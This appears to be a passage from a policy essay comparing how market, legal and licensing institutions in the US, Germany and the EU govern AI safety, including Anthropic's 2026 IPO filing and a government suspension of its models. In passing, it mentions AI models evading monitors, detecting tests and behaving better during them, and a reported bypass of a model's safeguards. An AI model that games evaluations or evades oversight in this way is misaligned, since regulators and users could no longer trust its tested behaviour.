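Investors in a liberal market economy have to learn from published information much of what German banks knew as insiders. American companies must publish a registration statement before they sell shares to the public, and investors can sue if it is misleading or leaves out something important. The EU has similar rules for share offerings, so the difference is one of emphasis.

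Anthropic filed its statement on 26 October 2026. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, found that risk factors took up 93 of the 335 pages, compared with 38 pages for SpaceX. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, counted 69,800 words in the section, more than four times as many as in Meta's. Anthropic warned that its models might develop too quickly for adequate safety measures, that AI systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale", and that the technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

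The risk disclosures in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) are remarkably frank for a company selling shares, but they tell investors little about how likely each risk is. Lawyers have good reason to list every danger they can think of, since a company that has warned of a risk is harder to sue when it happens. Officials do not check the substance either, and the filing carries the usual notice that the securities regulator has not passed judgement on its accuracy or adequacy. Investors learn mainly that a model could evade its monitors, whereas a bank with access to the company could ask how often this had happened and what the engineers did next.

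The filing also concerns risks to the investment. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, objected that the filing said little about the risks to everyone else and called for a second prospectus addressed to the public. The two kinds of risk can conflict, because caution can hurt investors. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026), Anthropic warned that additional safety testing could weaken its competitive position, so a shareholder could sensibly ask for fewer tests.

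Readers of Anthropic's S-1 disagreed even about whether the company was profitable. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, considered it profitable and attributed its reported loss of about $80 billion to an accounting effect of its rising value, whereas Ortutay described it as unprofitable under standard accounting rules. Mowshowitz also thought that Anthropic had played down both the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, and concluded that the company would not slow down unless its competitors did too.

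The warnings and criticism did not deter investors. On 18 November Anthropic set its share price at $83, above its earlier range of $70 to $78 (Ortutay, *Anthropic set to begin trading after pricing its stock at $83*, 2026). The shares rose on their first day of trading (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). Two days' prices are weak evidence, but they are what one would expect if investors thought most of the harm would fall on other people.

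### What could shareholders do?

Anthropic shareholders worried about safety could do little by voting. A trust whose members have no financial interest in the company generally chooses most of the board. On other matters, the founders can outvote everyone else combined, because their company owns a single share that carries 50.1 per cent of the votes. Anthropic's large business partners mostly hold shares with no vote at all. Mowshowitz adds that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

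This arrangement prevents anyone from taking Anthropic over against the founders' wishes, which protects it from the pressure for quick profits that Hall and Soskice associate with American stock markets. In that respect, its managers have much the same freedom as managers with patient capital. But German managers had to satisfy banks, large shareholders and employee representatives who knew the business. Anthropic's outside shareholders lack both that knowledge and the votes, so safety depends heavily on whether the founders and trustees want it.

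Investors could still refuse to provide more money. The offering raised about $81 billion, but Ortutay reported that Anthropic had committed to spend $900 billion on computing in the coming years, including $70 billion in the next 12 months. Unless revenue grows very quickly, Anthropic will have to return to investors or lenders, who could demand outside tests as a condition. But the same commitments make delay more expensive, because most of the bills will probably come due whether or not a new model is ready to sell.

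Some shareholders could also go to court. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance profit against its stated public purpose and the interests of the people it affects. Under Delaware law, shareholders can sue to enforce this duty if they own at least 2 per cent of the company or, once it is listed, shares worth at least $2 million. A pension fund could easily reach that threshold, though few private investors could. But the law protects directors whose decision was informed, free of personal interest and not plainly irrational, so a court would probably intervene only in an extreme case.

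Large index funds have the best financial reason to press for AI safety. They own shares in nearly every big company, so an AI accident that damaged the wider economy could cost them far more than slower growth at one developer. They have put pressure on companies over climate change, and research that De Haas and Popov cite associates ownership by the three largest fund managers with lower carbon emissions. Those funds could compare companies' emissions figures, but AI developers do not yet publish comparable figures on dangerous incidents or failed safety tests, so a fund would have trouble identifying the safest developer.

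## Liability and enforcement through the courts

Anyone hurt by an AI product can sue its maker, even if no bank, insurer or shareholder ever asked about the danger. The theory of two types of market economy predicts that these lawsuits will work better in liberal economies. This prediction fits the United States well, but it fits Britain and Ireland much less well because their civil courts resemble Germany's in several important ways.

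### How lawsuits can prevent accidents

Suppose a company sells AI software that sets insulin doses, and a better test would prevent ten overdoses a year, each doing $1 million of harm. If the company expects to pay for all ten, it will buy the test at any price up to $10 million. If only two patients in ten manage to sue and win, the test saves the company $2 million, so it won't spend $3 million on the test even though doing so would prevent $10 million of harm to patients.

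Several institutions affect how many patients win and how much they receive.

| Institution | United States | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Lawyers' fees | A lawyer can work for a share of the damages | Only within narrow limits |
| Legal costs | Each side normally pays its own | The loser pays most of the winner's |
| Evidence | Discovery gives each side wide access to the other's internal documents | A party usually has to identify the document it wants |
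| Group claims | One person can sue on behalf of thousands | Mainly consumer associations can sue for a group |
| Who decides | Often a jury | Judges |
| Punitive damages | Most states allow them for especially bad conduct | None |
| Other help for victims | Gaps in health insurance | Nearly universal health insurance |

The Manhattan Institute, a think tank that favours limits on American lawsuits, credits barriers like the German ones with sparing Europe a "litigation explosion". Fees and costs matter most to people without savings. Rehder (2009), in *"Adversarial legalism" in the German system of industrial relations?*, explains that Americans risk little by suing, because losers generally don't have to pay the winner's lawyer. A German patient who loses may have to pay both sides' lawyers.

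Social insurance also reduces the number of lawsuits. A patient whose treatment and sick pay are already covered has less reason to sue and smaller losses to claim. The company can still have to pay, however, because German health insurers can recover their costs from whoever was legally responsible.

Even in the United States, most victims never sue. The Harvard Medical Practice Study examined New York hospital records from 1984 and found that fewer than 2 per cent of patients injured by negligence filed a claim. More liability does not always mean fewer accidents, either. In 1994 Congress ended most liability for manufacturers of small aircraft more than 18 years old. Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok found in 2012 that accidents involving these aircraft then became less likely, probably because owners and pilots took more care. A hospital might likewise check its diagnostic software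 less carefully if it could always blame the supplier.

### The costs and benefits of adversarial legalism

Robert Kagan's term "adversarial legalism" covers much more than claims for compensation. In *Regulation in a Litigious State*, a January 2026 interview in The Regulatory Review, Kagan describes its legal contests as "party-and-lawyer dominated". Opposing lawyers find the evidence and choose the arguments, and they can challenge the rule itself as well as its application. Kagan contrasts this with the "bureaucratic legalism" of continental Europe, where judges have more control.

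Kagan thinks the United States relies on courts to enforce regulations mainly because Americans distrust government bureaucracy more than people in most parliamentary democracies do. Congress therefore lets private parties sue to enforce many regulations in case officials fail to. The division of power in American government gives campaigners another reason to go to court. Both causes are political, so another liberal market economy may not share them.

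Adversarial legalism probably benefits AI safety most by uncovering information. An essay in The Regulatory Review on Kagan's work credits litigation with exposing what institutions had hidden about asbestos and tobacco. A plaintiff's lawyer could similarly force an AI developer to hand over records of failed tests, or messages in which engineers discussed a danger. A German industry association might learn such things earlier, but only if its members chose to report them.

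The costs are high, however. Kagan and Axelrad's *Regulatory Encounters* collects ten case studies of multinational companies that ran similar operations in the United States and at least one other rich democracy. With some exceptions, American law imposed much higher costs and longer delays, including delays to permits, than the law of the other countries. Kagan concluded more tentatively that it often protected the public no better. The studies drew heavily on interviews with company officials, who can see legal bills more easily than the accidents that the law prevents. They also covered only large corporations, which may behave better than small ones without the threat of a lawsuit.

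Asbestos litigation showed both the benefits and the drawbacks of relying on the courts. Lawsuits revealed that manufacturers had known of the danger, but the research organisation RAND estimated in 2005 that claimants received only about 42 cents of every dollar spent on the litigation. Many had been ill for years before they were paid.

When asked in 2026 what role litigation should play in regulation, Kagan answered, "As little as possible." He made exceptions for companies that persistently or seriously break the rules, and for agencies whose rules have no basis in evidence. His advice is sensible where a competent regulator exists, but the United States has no general AI safety regulator, so its courts have to do work that Kagan would rather leave to officials.

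### Similar laws, different numbers of lawsuits

Under strict product liability, a manufacturer must pay for harm from a defective product even if it was not careless. The EU adopted this rule in a 1985 directive. *Strict Liability in the European Union* (2000) reports that the rule's supporters borrowed much of their reasoning from the American judge Roger Traynor. Countries around the world then copied the European version. Reimann (2003), in *Product Liability in a Global Context*, called its spread a "hollow victory" because in most countries it hardly changed what people sued over or how often. If similar rules produce many lawsuits in one country and few in another, the difference is probably due to rules on legal fees, evidence and damages, and to the other institutions around the courts.

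The Volkswagen emissions scandal shows how large the difference can be. In 2016 the company agreed to spend up to $14.7 billion to settle American claims over about 475,000 cars, or roughly $31,000 a car. In 2020 it agreed to pay up to 830 million euros to as many as 260,000 German owners, or about 3,200 euros each. This exaggerates the gap, since the American figure includes the cost of buying back cars and environmental projects. But the German owners also had to wait until 2018, when parliament, largely because of this scandal, created a new kind of lawsuit that a consumer association could bring on behalf of many owners.

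In civil litigation, Britain and Ireland are closer to Germany than to the United States. English courts rarely use juries in civil cases or award punitive damages, and the National Health Service treats accident victims free of charge. In England, only competition claims can proceed as American-style class actions, which include everyone affected unless they opt out. Ireland abolished juries for most personal injury cases in 1988 and still bars outside investors from funding most lawsuits. The Netherlands, a coordinated economy, has allowed opt-out class actions for damages since 2020. A firm that sold the same faulty AI product in Amsterdam and Dublin might therefore face a greater risk from a mass claim in Amsterdam.

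### Who pays when companies share the risk?

Most businesses buy their AI from another company, so contracts often determine who ultimately pays for an accident. Suppose a hospital pays $50,000 a year for software that reads scans. The software misses a tumour, and the patient wins $2 million from the hospital. If the contract limits the supplier's liability to one year's fee, the hospital pays the other $1.95 million, even though only the supplier can correct the software.

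An American court would normally enforce that limit between two businesses. A German court might not, because German law lets judges strike out unfair standard terms even when both parties are companies. Steven Casper and Gunther Teubner each wrote about such differences in the volume that set out varieties of capitalism theory. Casper's earlier paper, *The legal framework for corporate governance* (1998), describes German contract law as highly regulative and notes that American courts do not regulate how firms divide risk. American firms work out their own terms, while German trade associations help create standard frameworks for whole industries.

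Casper thought that the American approach encouraged more radical innovation and that the German one restrained opportunism. For AI safety, the German approach has the advantage of keeping some of the cost of a flaw with the company that can fix it. A large American hospital group could negotiate the same result, but a small clinic would probably have to accept the supplier's terms.

Teubner (1998) argued that the same legal rule would work differently in the two types of economy. His example was the duty to act in good faith, which an EU directive on consumer contracts had brought into British law. German courts use good faith to make long-term partners cooperate, share information and sometimes renegotiate. They can also refer to standards that associations have negotiated. British courts seldom have such standards to rely on, so Teubner expected them to turn good faith into a limit on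 abuses of power by strong companies.

One of Teubner's examples is weaker than he suggests. A British farming company lost a cabbage crop worth about £61,000 because of bad seed, and the seller's terms limited compensation to the seed's price of about £200. In 1983 the House of Lords refused to enforce the limit. Teubner says the whole trade's use of similar terms counted against the seller. But the leading judgment called this evidence equivocal by itself, and relied more on the fact that seed merchants often paid more than their terms required. His general point is still relevant to AI, because the EU is about to apply one set of product liability rules in both Ireland and Germany.

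### The EU's new product liability law

From 9 December 2026, a new EU directive will treat software, including AI, as a product. It applies only to products that reach the market after that date, so its effect in court won't be clear for years.

Suppose the insulin software puts a woman in Munich in hospital. She must prove that the software was defective and that the defect harmed her, but not that the company was careless. If her claim is plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, such as test results, though within tighter limits than American discovery. If the company refuses, the court will presume that the software was defective. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link if the technology makes proof excessively difficult and she shows that the defect or link is likely.

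*Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) explains that the company may also be liable for a faulty update, or for failing to provide a security update while the software is under its control. If the company is outside the EU, the injured person can usually sue its importer or European representative. Germany will abolish its cap of 85 million euros on liability for injuries from the same defect.

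The directive still leaves out some of the most common harms from AI. It covers injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property, and the loss of private data. It does not cover job applicants rejected by biased software or borrowers unfairly refused by a bank's model. It also excludes damage to business property, and Wagner (2024) sees no good reason for this. Chatbots are a harder case because the directive does not treat information as a product. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice held that a newspaper was not defective merely because it printed dangerous health advice. A chatbot's maker could argue that a harmful answer is also just information, while the victim would blame the design of the software that produced it.

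The AI liability directive would have helped in some of these cases by making it easier to obtain evidence about high-risk systems. It would also have let courts presume that a company's breach of a relevant duty of care caused the AI's harmful output. The Commission dropped the directive in February 2025 because it foresaw no agreement, so rejected job applicants must rely on national law and existing discrimination rules.

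Countries have moved at different speeds on the product liability directive. The German government introduced its bill in December 2025 as the first comprehensive reform since 1989, according to the Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2025). The Bundestag passed it in October 2026, *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026) reported. Ireland's enterprise department said it expected to meet the deadline, according to William Fry's *Transposition of Revised Product Liability Regime by 2026*. Austria, a coordinated economy like Germany, still had no government bill in parliament five days before the deadline, Januschewsky found.

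Businesses in both Germany and Ireland expect more lawsuits. *Product liability extended*, from DIHK, the association of German chambers of commerce, predicts a greater willingness to litigate. In *Producer pays*, written for Ireland's Law Society, Grehan expects group claims to multiply. The new directive removes some obstacles to suing, but the 1985 directive also looked generous to claimants on paper. National rules will still largely determine lawyers' fees, the size of awards and the risk of paying the other side's costs.

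### Is Europe becoming more like America?

The political scientist R. Daniel Kelemen argued in *Eurolegalism* (2011) that the EU was making Europe more litigious. The EU has few officials to enforce its rules and its power is divided, so its lawmakers write detailed rights and let people enforce them in national courts. Opening markets also brings in foreign firms that are outside the old national networks and cannot rely on informal understandings. Kelemen found this pattern in securities regulation, competition law and disability rights, though he expected Europe's system to be a milder version of the American one.

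Germany's railways are a good test, because labour relations are where German associations have traditionally been strongest. Rehder studied a dispute between Deutsche Bahn, the state-owned railway, and GDL, a small train drivers' union that wanted its own pay agreement. The larger rail union had accepted many concessions to save jobs. When GDL announced strikes in 2007, the company went to labour courts in three states. The courts at first allowed strikes only on local and regional trains. A later ruling allowed them on all trains, and the biggest rail strike in German history followed. GDL won its own agreement in January 2008.

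Rehder attributes this to competition, which had weakened the associations, and to German labour law, which left much of the rule-making to judges. Collective agreements covered almost 90 per cent of the workforce until the 1990s, but only 62 per cent by the mid-2000s. Rehder acknowledges that the railways were an unusual case, with three unions and a recent restructuring. But the study shows that a coordinated economy can turn to the courts when its associations no longer settle disputes.

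The rail dispute does not show that Germany has American-style liability, because nobody in it was seeking millions in damages and lawyers' profits played little part. German workers who want to sue as a group also generally need their union, whereas an American law firm can assemble a class without one. Group litigation may therefore strengthen associations in Germany but compete with them in the United States.

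The EU has adopted something closer to the German model for consumers. Since 2023, its rules on representative actions have let approved bodies, such as consumer associations, seek compensation for many people at once, including over defective products and breaches of the AI Act. German consumers must sign up to benefit, and German law caps an outside funder's share of the proceeds at 10 per cent. The cap protects consumers from paying too much, but few investors will finance a difficult case about an AI model on those terms. An association with a small legal budget will have to choose carefully whom to sue.

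### American lawsuits over chatbots

The best-known American case began in October 2024, when Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, the developer of the Character.AI chatbot app, and Google, which had close ties to it. Her 14-year-old son had died by suicide after becoming deeply attached to one of the app's characters. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of the claims go ahead. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas it expressed. She also declined, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was protected speech. In January 2026 the companies agreed to settle this case and several similar ones on undisclosed terms.

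The parents of Adam Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025. Their 16-year-old son had died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT. OpenAI denied responsibility and argued that Adam had misused ChatGPT. Seven more suits over suicides and severe psychological harm were filed against the company that November. None of these cases had reached a jury by the start of 2026.

The companies did change their products. OpenAI announced parental controls a week after the Raines sued, and Character Technologies barred under-18s from open-ended conversations with its chatbots in November 2025. This is some of the best evidence that lawsuits can make AI safer, but their effect is hard to separate from that of other pressures, such as a federal inquiry into companion chatbots and a new California law on them. Other developers also learn little from confidential settlements about which safeguards a court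 would require.

American plaintiffs do not always do better than German ones. Mark Walters, a radio host, sued OpenAI in Georgia after ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that he had been accused of embezzlement. OpenAI won in May 2025, partly because the journalist had not believed the answer and the company had warned users about errors. Four months later, a Hamburg court ordered xAI to stop its chatbot Grok from repeating a false claim that the campaign group Campact received taxpayers' money. The facts differ, and the German order was provisional and awarded no damages, but it shows that a court can get an AI system corrected quickly without juries or large awards.

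### Small losses spread over many people

Courts work badly when each victim loses little. If an AI shopping assistant overcharges 10 million people by $20 each, the total harm is $200 million, but nobody will hire a lawyer to recover $20. A class action can solve this, but many American companies require customers to use private arbitration and give up the right to sue as a group. The Supreme Court largely upheld such terms in 2011.

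Victims often do not know that an AI system has harmed them. Derek Mobley, an American in his forties, applied for more than 100 jobs through the hiring software company Workday and got none of them. He sued the company in 2023, and in May 2025 a federal judge allowed an age discrimination claim to go ahead on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over. Workday said employers had used its software to reject about 1.1 billion applications in the period at issue. The judge did not decide whether the software discriminated, but few of those applicants could have investigated that alone. Group claims can also discourage caution, as the September 2026 antitrust suit over slower AI development shows.

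### Harm that a company cannot pay for

Suppose a precaution cuts the chance of an AI accident that would do $100 billion of harm from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent. The precaution is worth 0.005 × $100 billion, or $500 million, to society. The developer has assets of $10 billion and a 30 per cent chance of being made to pay if the accident happens. It cannot lose more than it has, so it gains only 0.005 × 0.3 × $10 billion, or $15 million, from the precaution. If better courts raised the chance of being made to pay to 90 per cent, the developer would gain $45 million.

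| Developer's assets | Gain if courts make it pay 30% of the time | Gain if courts make it pay 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | $15 million | $45 million |
| $100 billion | $150 million | $450 million |

If the precaution costs $100 million, only the larger developer will take it, whichever court system applies. The limit on what a company can pay therefore matters more here than the quality of the courts. A developer's stock market value is a poor guide to that limit, because its shares could become almost worthless after a catastrophe.

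Punitive damages can make up for weak enforcement, but not for a company's inability to pay. If courts catch a company only 30 per cent of the time, they could multiply its damages by 10/3 to restore the incentive. A company with $10 billion could pay the resulting $3.3 billion for a $1 billion accident. A $100 billion accident would take everything the company owns even without the multiplier.

The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed getting round this by awarding punitive damages for smaller accidents that could easily have been catastrophic. Suppose the same carelessness causes 100 accidents of $10 million each for every $100 billion catastrophe. Adding $1 billion to the damages for each small accident would make developers pay for the catastrophe in advance. This works only if carelessness that could cause a catastrophe causes small accidents first, and if a court can estimate the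 chance of something that has never occurred. The extra award would also be 100 times the actual harm from each small accident, and the Supreme Court said in 2003 that few awards of ten times or more would be constitutional.

Weil's idea would be even harder to adopt in Germany. German law has no punitive damages, and in 1992 the Federal Court of Justice refused to enforce the punitive part of a Californian judgment. American law has an advantage here in principle, but most other liberal economies share it only weakly.

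Liability can also be pooled across an industry, as it is in American nuclear power. Reactor operators must carry insurance, and if the damages from an accident exceed it, they all contribute to a shared fund. The insurance and the fund together provide about $16 billion, which may be more than a single operator could pay victims, but the law also caps the industry's liability at roughly that amount. Because the operator that caused the accident pays only part of the damages, the fund does little to make each operator more careful, but it does give operators a reason to monitor one another. A similar fund for frontier AI would give the members of the Frontier Model Forum a financial reason to inspect one another, which they have so far lacked.

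## Licensing and approval before release

Lawsuits do little to deter a company that could never pay for a catastrophe, but a public authority can still refuse it a licence to sell a dangerous product. The theory of coordinated and liberal market economies predicts little about where licensing will work, because licensing relies mainly on the state. Experience with factories, medicines and cars also shows no clear divide between the two types of economy.

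### What a licensing authority needs

Suppose a developer applies to release a model that is unusually good at finding software flaws. The authority needs the legal power to refuse, or the developer can ignore its decision. It also needs staff who can judge whether the model would help someone break into a hospital's network. Those staff must have access to the model, preferably with its safeguards switched off, because criminals may find a way to bypass them. The authority must also follow a fair procedure and have evidence for its conclusions, so that its decision can withstand a challenge in court.

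Parliaments supply most of what licensing needs through laws and budgets. A German industry association could help design the tests, but an American agency could hire engineers from the same companies. Staff may be the hardest part to supply in either country. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026), in *AI Governance by Phone Call*, question whether CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, could handle every new model, and note that developers recently released six in three months. At that rate, CAISI would be testing about six models at any time if each review took 90 days. With 30-day reviews, it would be testing about two, but would have a third of the time for each.

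Licensing rules are especially hard to defend in court in the United States because of its constitution. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether a model's weights, the numbers that make it up, count as speech, but thinks any licensing regime should protect free speech either way. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, argues that Supreme Court rulings leave only a narrow path for federal rules on models that anyone can download. Britain is also a liberal market economy, but it would not face this problem because its courts cannot strike down an Act of Parliament.

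### One company's paint shops in two countries

In a chapter of Kagan and Axelrad's collection, John Dwyer, Richard Brooks and Alan Marco made an unusually fair comparison of American and German licensing. They followed Ford's applications for air pollution permits at four plants where the company wanted to change how it painted vehicles.

| Plant | Application | Permit | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
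| St. Paul, Minnesota | March 1986 | June 1991 | 5 years 3 months |
| Edison, New Jersey | August 1987 | November 1994 | 7 years 3 months |
| Cologne | March 1987 | August 1988 | 17 months |
| Saarlouis, Germany | February 1993 | June 1993 | Under 5 months |

The pollution controls were similar in both countries and generally cost between $20 million and $30 million. *The Political and Legal Causes of Regulatory Delay in the United States*, a paper on the same four cases, describes the American process as much slower and "more conflictual". Because of the delay, temporary limits on production may have reduced the St. Paul plant's output by more than 100,000 trucks, and Edison could not use a popular new type of paint for several years. Ford found New Jersey's officials antagonistic, while the officials blamed Ford for not giving them essential information.

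To explain the differences between the American and German cases, Dwyer, Brooks and Marco point to America's public participation, more detailed rules and federal supervision of the states, rather than to adversarial legalism. Lawyers and lawsuits had almost no direct part in either American case. American law required public notice and a meeting before every permit. In Germany, a plant that did not increase its emissions could avoid public notice, and Ford cut emissions at Saarlouis partly for that reason. German officials also agreed with Ford, before it applied, on what information they needed, and neither practice required a strong industry association.

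The slower process helped people near the St. Paul plant, who had complained about paint smells since at least 1979. During the permit dispute, the state set up a task force of residents, officials and health experts, and Ford then spent $4.4 million on changes that ended the complaints. In Cologne, officials accepted that some neighbours would still smell paint about 5 per cent of the time. These cases show that hearings can uncover a problem that engineers and officials have neglected, though four plants of one company cannot establish national averages. An AI regulator would have to hold hearings much faster, since five years is longer than most models stay on sale.

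### How the United States became strict about medicines

In September 1960 an American company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in West Germany. Under a 1938 law, a company could sell a new medicine after 60 days unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) objected. Frances Kelsey, the FDA's reviewer, repeatedly found the evidence of safety inadequate, which restarted the 60 days each time. The German manufacturer withdrew thalidomide in November 1961, after doctors linked it to severe malformations in babies. The drug had harmed thousands of children in West Germany and comparatively few in the United States.

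The historian Arthur Daemmrich compared drug regulation in the United States and Germany in *Pharmacopolitics* (2004). West Germany left much of the testing and monitoring of medicines to companies and the organised medical profession, and doctors reported side effects to their profession's own drug commission. A 1961 law required companies to register new medicines but not to prove that they worked. Companies did not need state approval based on evidence of safety and effectiveness until 1978, and even then the authority consulted commissions of outside experts. This is largely what the theory predicts for a coordinated economy.

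The American half of the comparison fits less well. Before 1962, a company could sell a new medicine if the FDA did not answer its application. That year Congress required companies to show that a new medicine worked and to wait for the FDA's approval before selling it. This gave a liberal market economy one of the world's strictest approval systems about 15 years before Germany introduced a comparable one.

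In *Reputation and Power* (2010), the political scientist Daniel Carpenter argues that companies deferred to the FDA because doctors, scientists and Congress trusted it, and that its officials were already asking whether medicines worked before the 1962 law required it. The FDA built this trust over decades, whereas CAISI is far younger and has no statutory power to refuse a release.

Strict approval rules can also delay useful products. In the 1970s, critics complained of a "drug lag" because useful medicines often reached British patients years before American ones. Since 1992, drug companies have paid fees that let the FDA hire more reviewers, and in return the agency has set target dates for its decisions. Carpenter and two colleagues found in 2008 that medicines approved just before a deadline were more likely to run into safety problems later, although the FDA disputed the analysis.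 A 30-day limit on reviewing an AI model could put the same pressure on regulators to approve it.

### What type approval missed at Volkswagen

New cars in the EU need type approval, which means a national authority must approve a model before the manufacturer can sell it. The manufacturer can choose any member state's authority, and the approval is valid throughout the EU. Before the Volkswagen scandal, the emissions test took place entirely in a laboratory. Volkswagen's software detected the test and turned the pollution controls fully on, then reduced them on the road.

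American regulators also missed this at first. The EPA must certify a car's emissions before sale, and it had certified Volkswagen's diesels for years. The discovery began when the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, paid engineers at West Virginia University to measure exhaust on the road. In 2014 they reported that one Volkswagen emitted up to 35 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides. California's air regulator then ran its own tests. In 2015 it and the EPA refused to certify Volkswagen's next diesel models until the company explained the results, and Volkswagen admitted the deception that September.

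The European Commission's own scientists had also reported high emissions on the road in 2011, but no national authority pursued the matter as far as the Americans did. Germany had reason to be lenient with its largest manufacturer, and the close ties that help coordination may have made it more lenient. But Britain, a liberal economy, had also approved cars from the Volkswagen group, and its authority found nothing either. The EU has since added road tests, and from 2020 the Commission has been able to check cars itself and fine manufacturers up to 30,000 euros per car.

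Some AI models can detect tests and may behave better during them, so an authority that tests a model only before release could make the same mistake as the car regulators. It would also need to check how the model behaves in ordinary use, and let outsiders do the same. The threat to withhold the next approval was also useful, because it made Volkswagen give an explanation that more than a year of questions had not produced.

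### AI that already needs approval

Some everyday AI already needs a licence. An American company that sells software for detecting strokes on scans normally needs the FDA's permission. By mid-2025 the FDA had authorised more than 1,200 medical devices that use AI, most of them through a route that requires only that a device be substantially equivalent to one already on sale. In the EU, a notified body certifies such software. European patients, in Ireland as well as in Germany, therefore depend more on private testers, while American patients depend more on a public authority.

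A 2021 German law requires driverless cars to have approval from the federal motor authority for the vehicle and from a state authority for the area of operation. California also requires permits, and in October 2023 it suspended those of the driverless taxi company Cruise after a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian. The state accused Cruise of not showing officials the whole video. Many other American states did not require a permit that they could have suspended.

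The EU's AI Act mostly does not require licences for AI. The developer of a frontier model must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model reaching the threshold for systemic risk, and signatories of the Code of Practice normally report on a model by the time of release, but none of them has to wait for a reply before releasing it. The Commission's power to withdraw a model is closer to a product recall than to a licence. Makers of high-risk systems will mostly assess their own products and will often have to register them in an EU database, but registration does not involve approval.

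### How Washington came to control releases in 2026

The United States had no law for licensing frontier models in 2026, but that summer its government decided who could use several of them. This began with an order that ruled out licensing. The White House had planned a signing ceremony in May but cancelled it about three hours beforehand. David Sacks, the president's former AI adviser, had called the president that morning, and some in the industry feared that voluntary reviews would become compulsory.

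President Trump signed a revised version on 2 June, published in the Federal Register as *Executive Order 14409* (2026). The head of the National Security Agency decides which models it covers, using classified tests of their hacking ability. Developers can voluntarily give the government access for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" get the model. The draft had allowed 90 days, according to Lawfare. The order states that it authorises no mandatory licensing or "preclearance" of AI models. Officials would have needed a statute to impose that lawfully, and the law journal Just Security expected the courts to stop them if they tried without one.

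Ten days later the Commerce Department used an existing statute. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the department ordered it to deny all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, access to its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably separate users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. Rozenshtein (2026) explains in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that export law lets the department impose a licence requirement at once by sending a company a private letter, with no public consultation. Officials had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but never to control access to an AI model.

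Sacks said that a partner of both Anthropic and the government had shown how to get past Fable's safeguards and obtain a working cyber weapon, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the method was narrow and exposed only minor flaws, which other public models could also find.

Mythos 5 returned to selected organisations from 26 June, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). In exchange, Anthropic agreed to report security risks and to work with the government on release protocols for future models. The department reserved the right to restore the controls if the company broke its commitments or circumstances changed, according to Cybersecurity News (2026).

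On 26 June, OpenAI agreed to a government request without waiting for a letter, and released its GPT-5.6 models only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reported that OpenAI did not want this to become "the long-term default". The administration approved a general release less than two weeks later.

Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026), an October article for Lawfare, calls the result a "de facto" licensing system. Conner works at a think tank that often opposes the Trump administration, but *What Should Be Done* (2026), published in June by the Foundation for American Innovation, which is much friendlier to the technology industry, reached a similar conclusion. Both are right about how the system worked that summer, because a developer with a new model had just seen the government take a rival's model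 off the market and had good reason to ask permission.

The type of economy probably explains little of this result, strange as it is for the country that Hall and Soskice used as their example of a liberal market economy. The developers were American, their models had become good at hacking, and the president already had broad powers over exports. A German government with the same powers would have had no comparable company to use them on.

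### Can companies predict or challenge the decisions?

A developer can plan for a licence if it knows the test, the deadline and the grounds for refusal. In 2026 developers knew little of this. The White House said on 3 August that its voluntary framework for testing AI models was final, but Wang (2026), in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*, reported that it had not disclosed the document, the measures it would use or the starting date. The framework was still secret in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Developers may have seen more than the public, but a start-up with no contacts in Washington had no way to read the test and prepare for it.

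The US administration asked developers not to share unreleased models with Britain's AI Security Institute, then dropped the request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), which cited a British newspaper.

The reasons for decisions were also hard to find out. Anthropic said that the letter of 12 June gave no details of the security concern. S&P Global (2026) reported that the official in charge of export controls later told Congress that no other agency had reviewed the decision or needed to. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) noted that nobody outside the government could tell why it had singled out Anthropic, which was already in a separate dispute with the Pentagon. If the danger was real, secrecy may have been justified for a few days because a published description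 could have helped attackers, but keeping the criteria secret for months is harder to justify.

A court might have found the order unlawful. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that answering a foreigner's question counts as exporting a model. The user sees the answer but not the weights, and the export rules have treated cloud computing as a service outside their scope. The department could reply that a foreign company can copy much of a model's ability by training another model on its answers. But under the same rules, giving a finished program to a foreigner in the United States is not an export, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it.

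One company sued on 23 June, but the government lifted the controls a week later, before any court had settled the question. Export decisions are also largely exempt from the American statute normally used to challenge federal agencies, so a plaintiff has to rely on narrower arguments. OpenAI had even less to challenge because it had agreed to a request, which a court cannot easily overturn.

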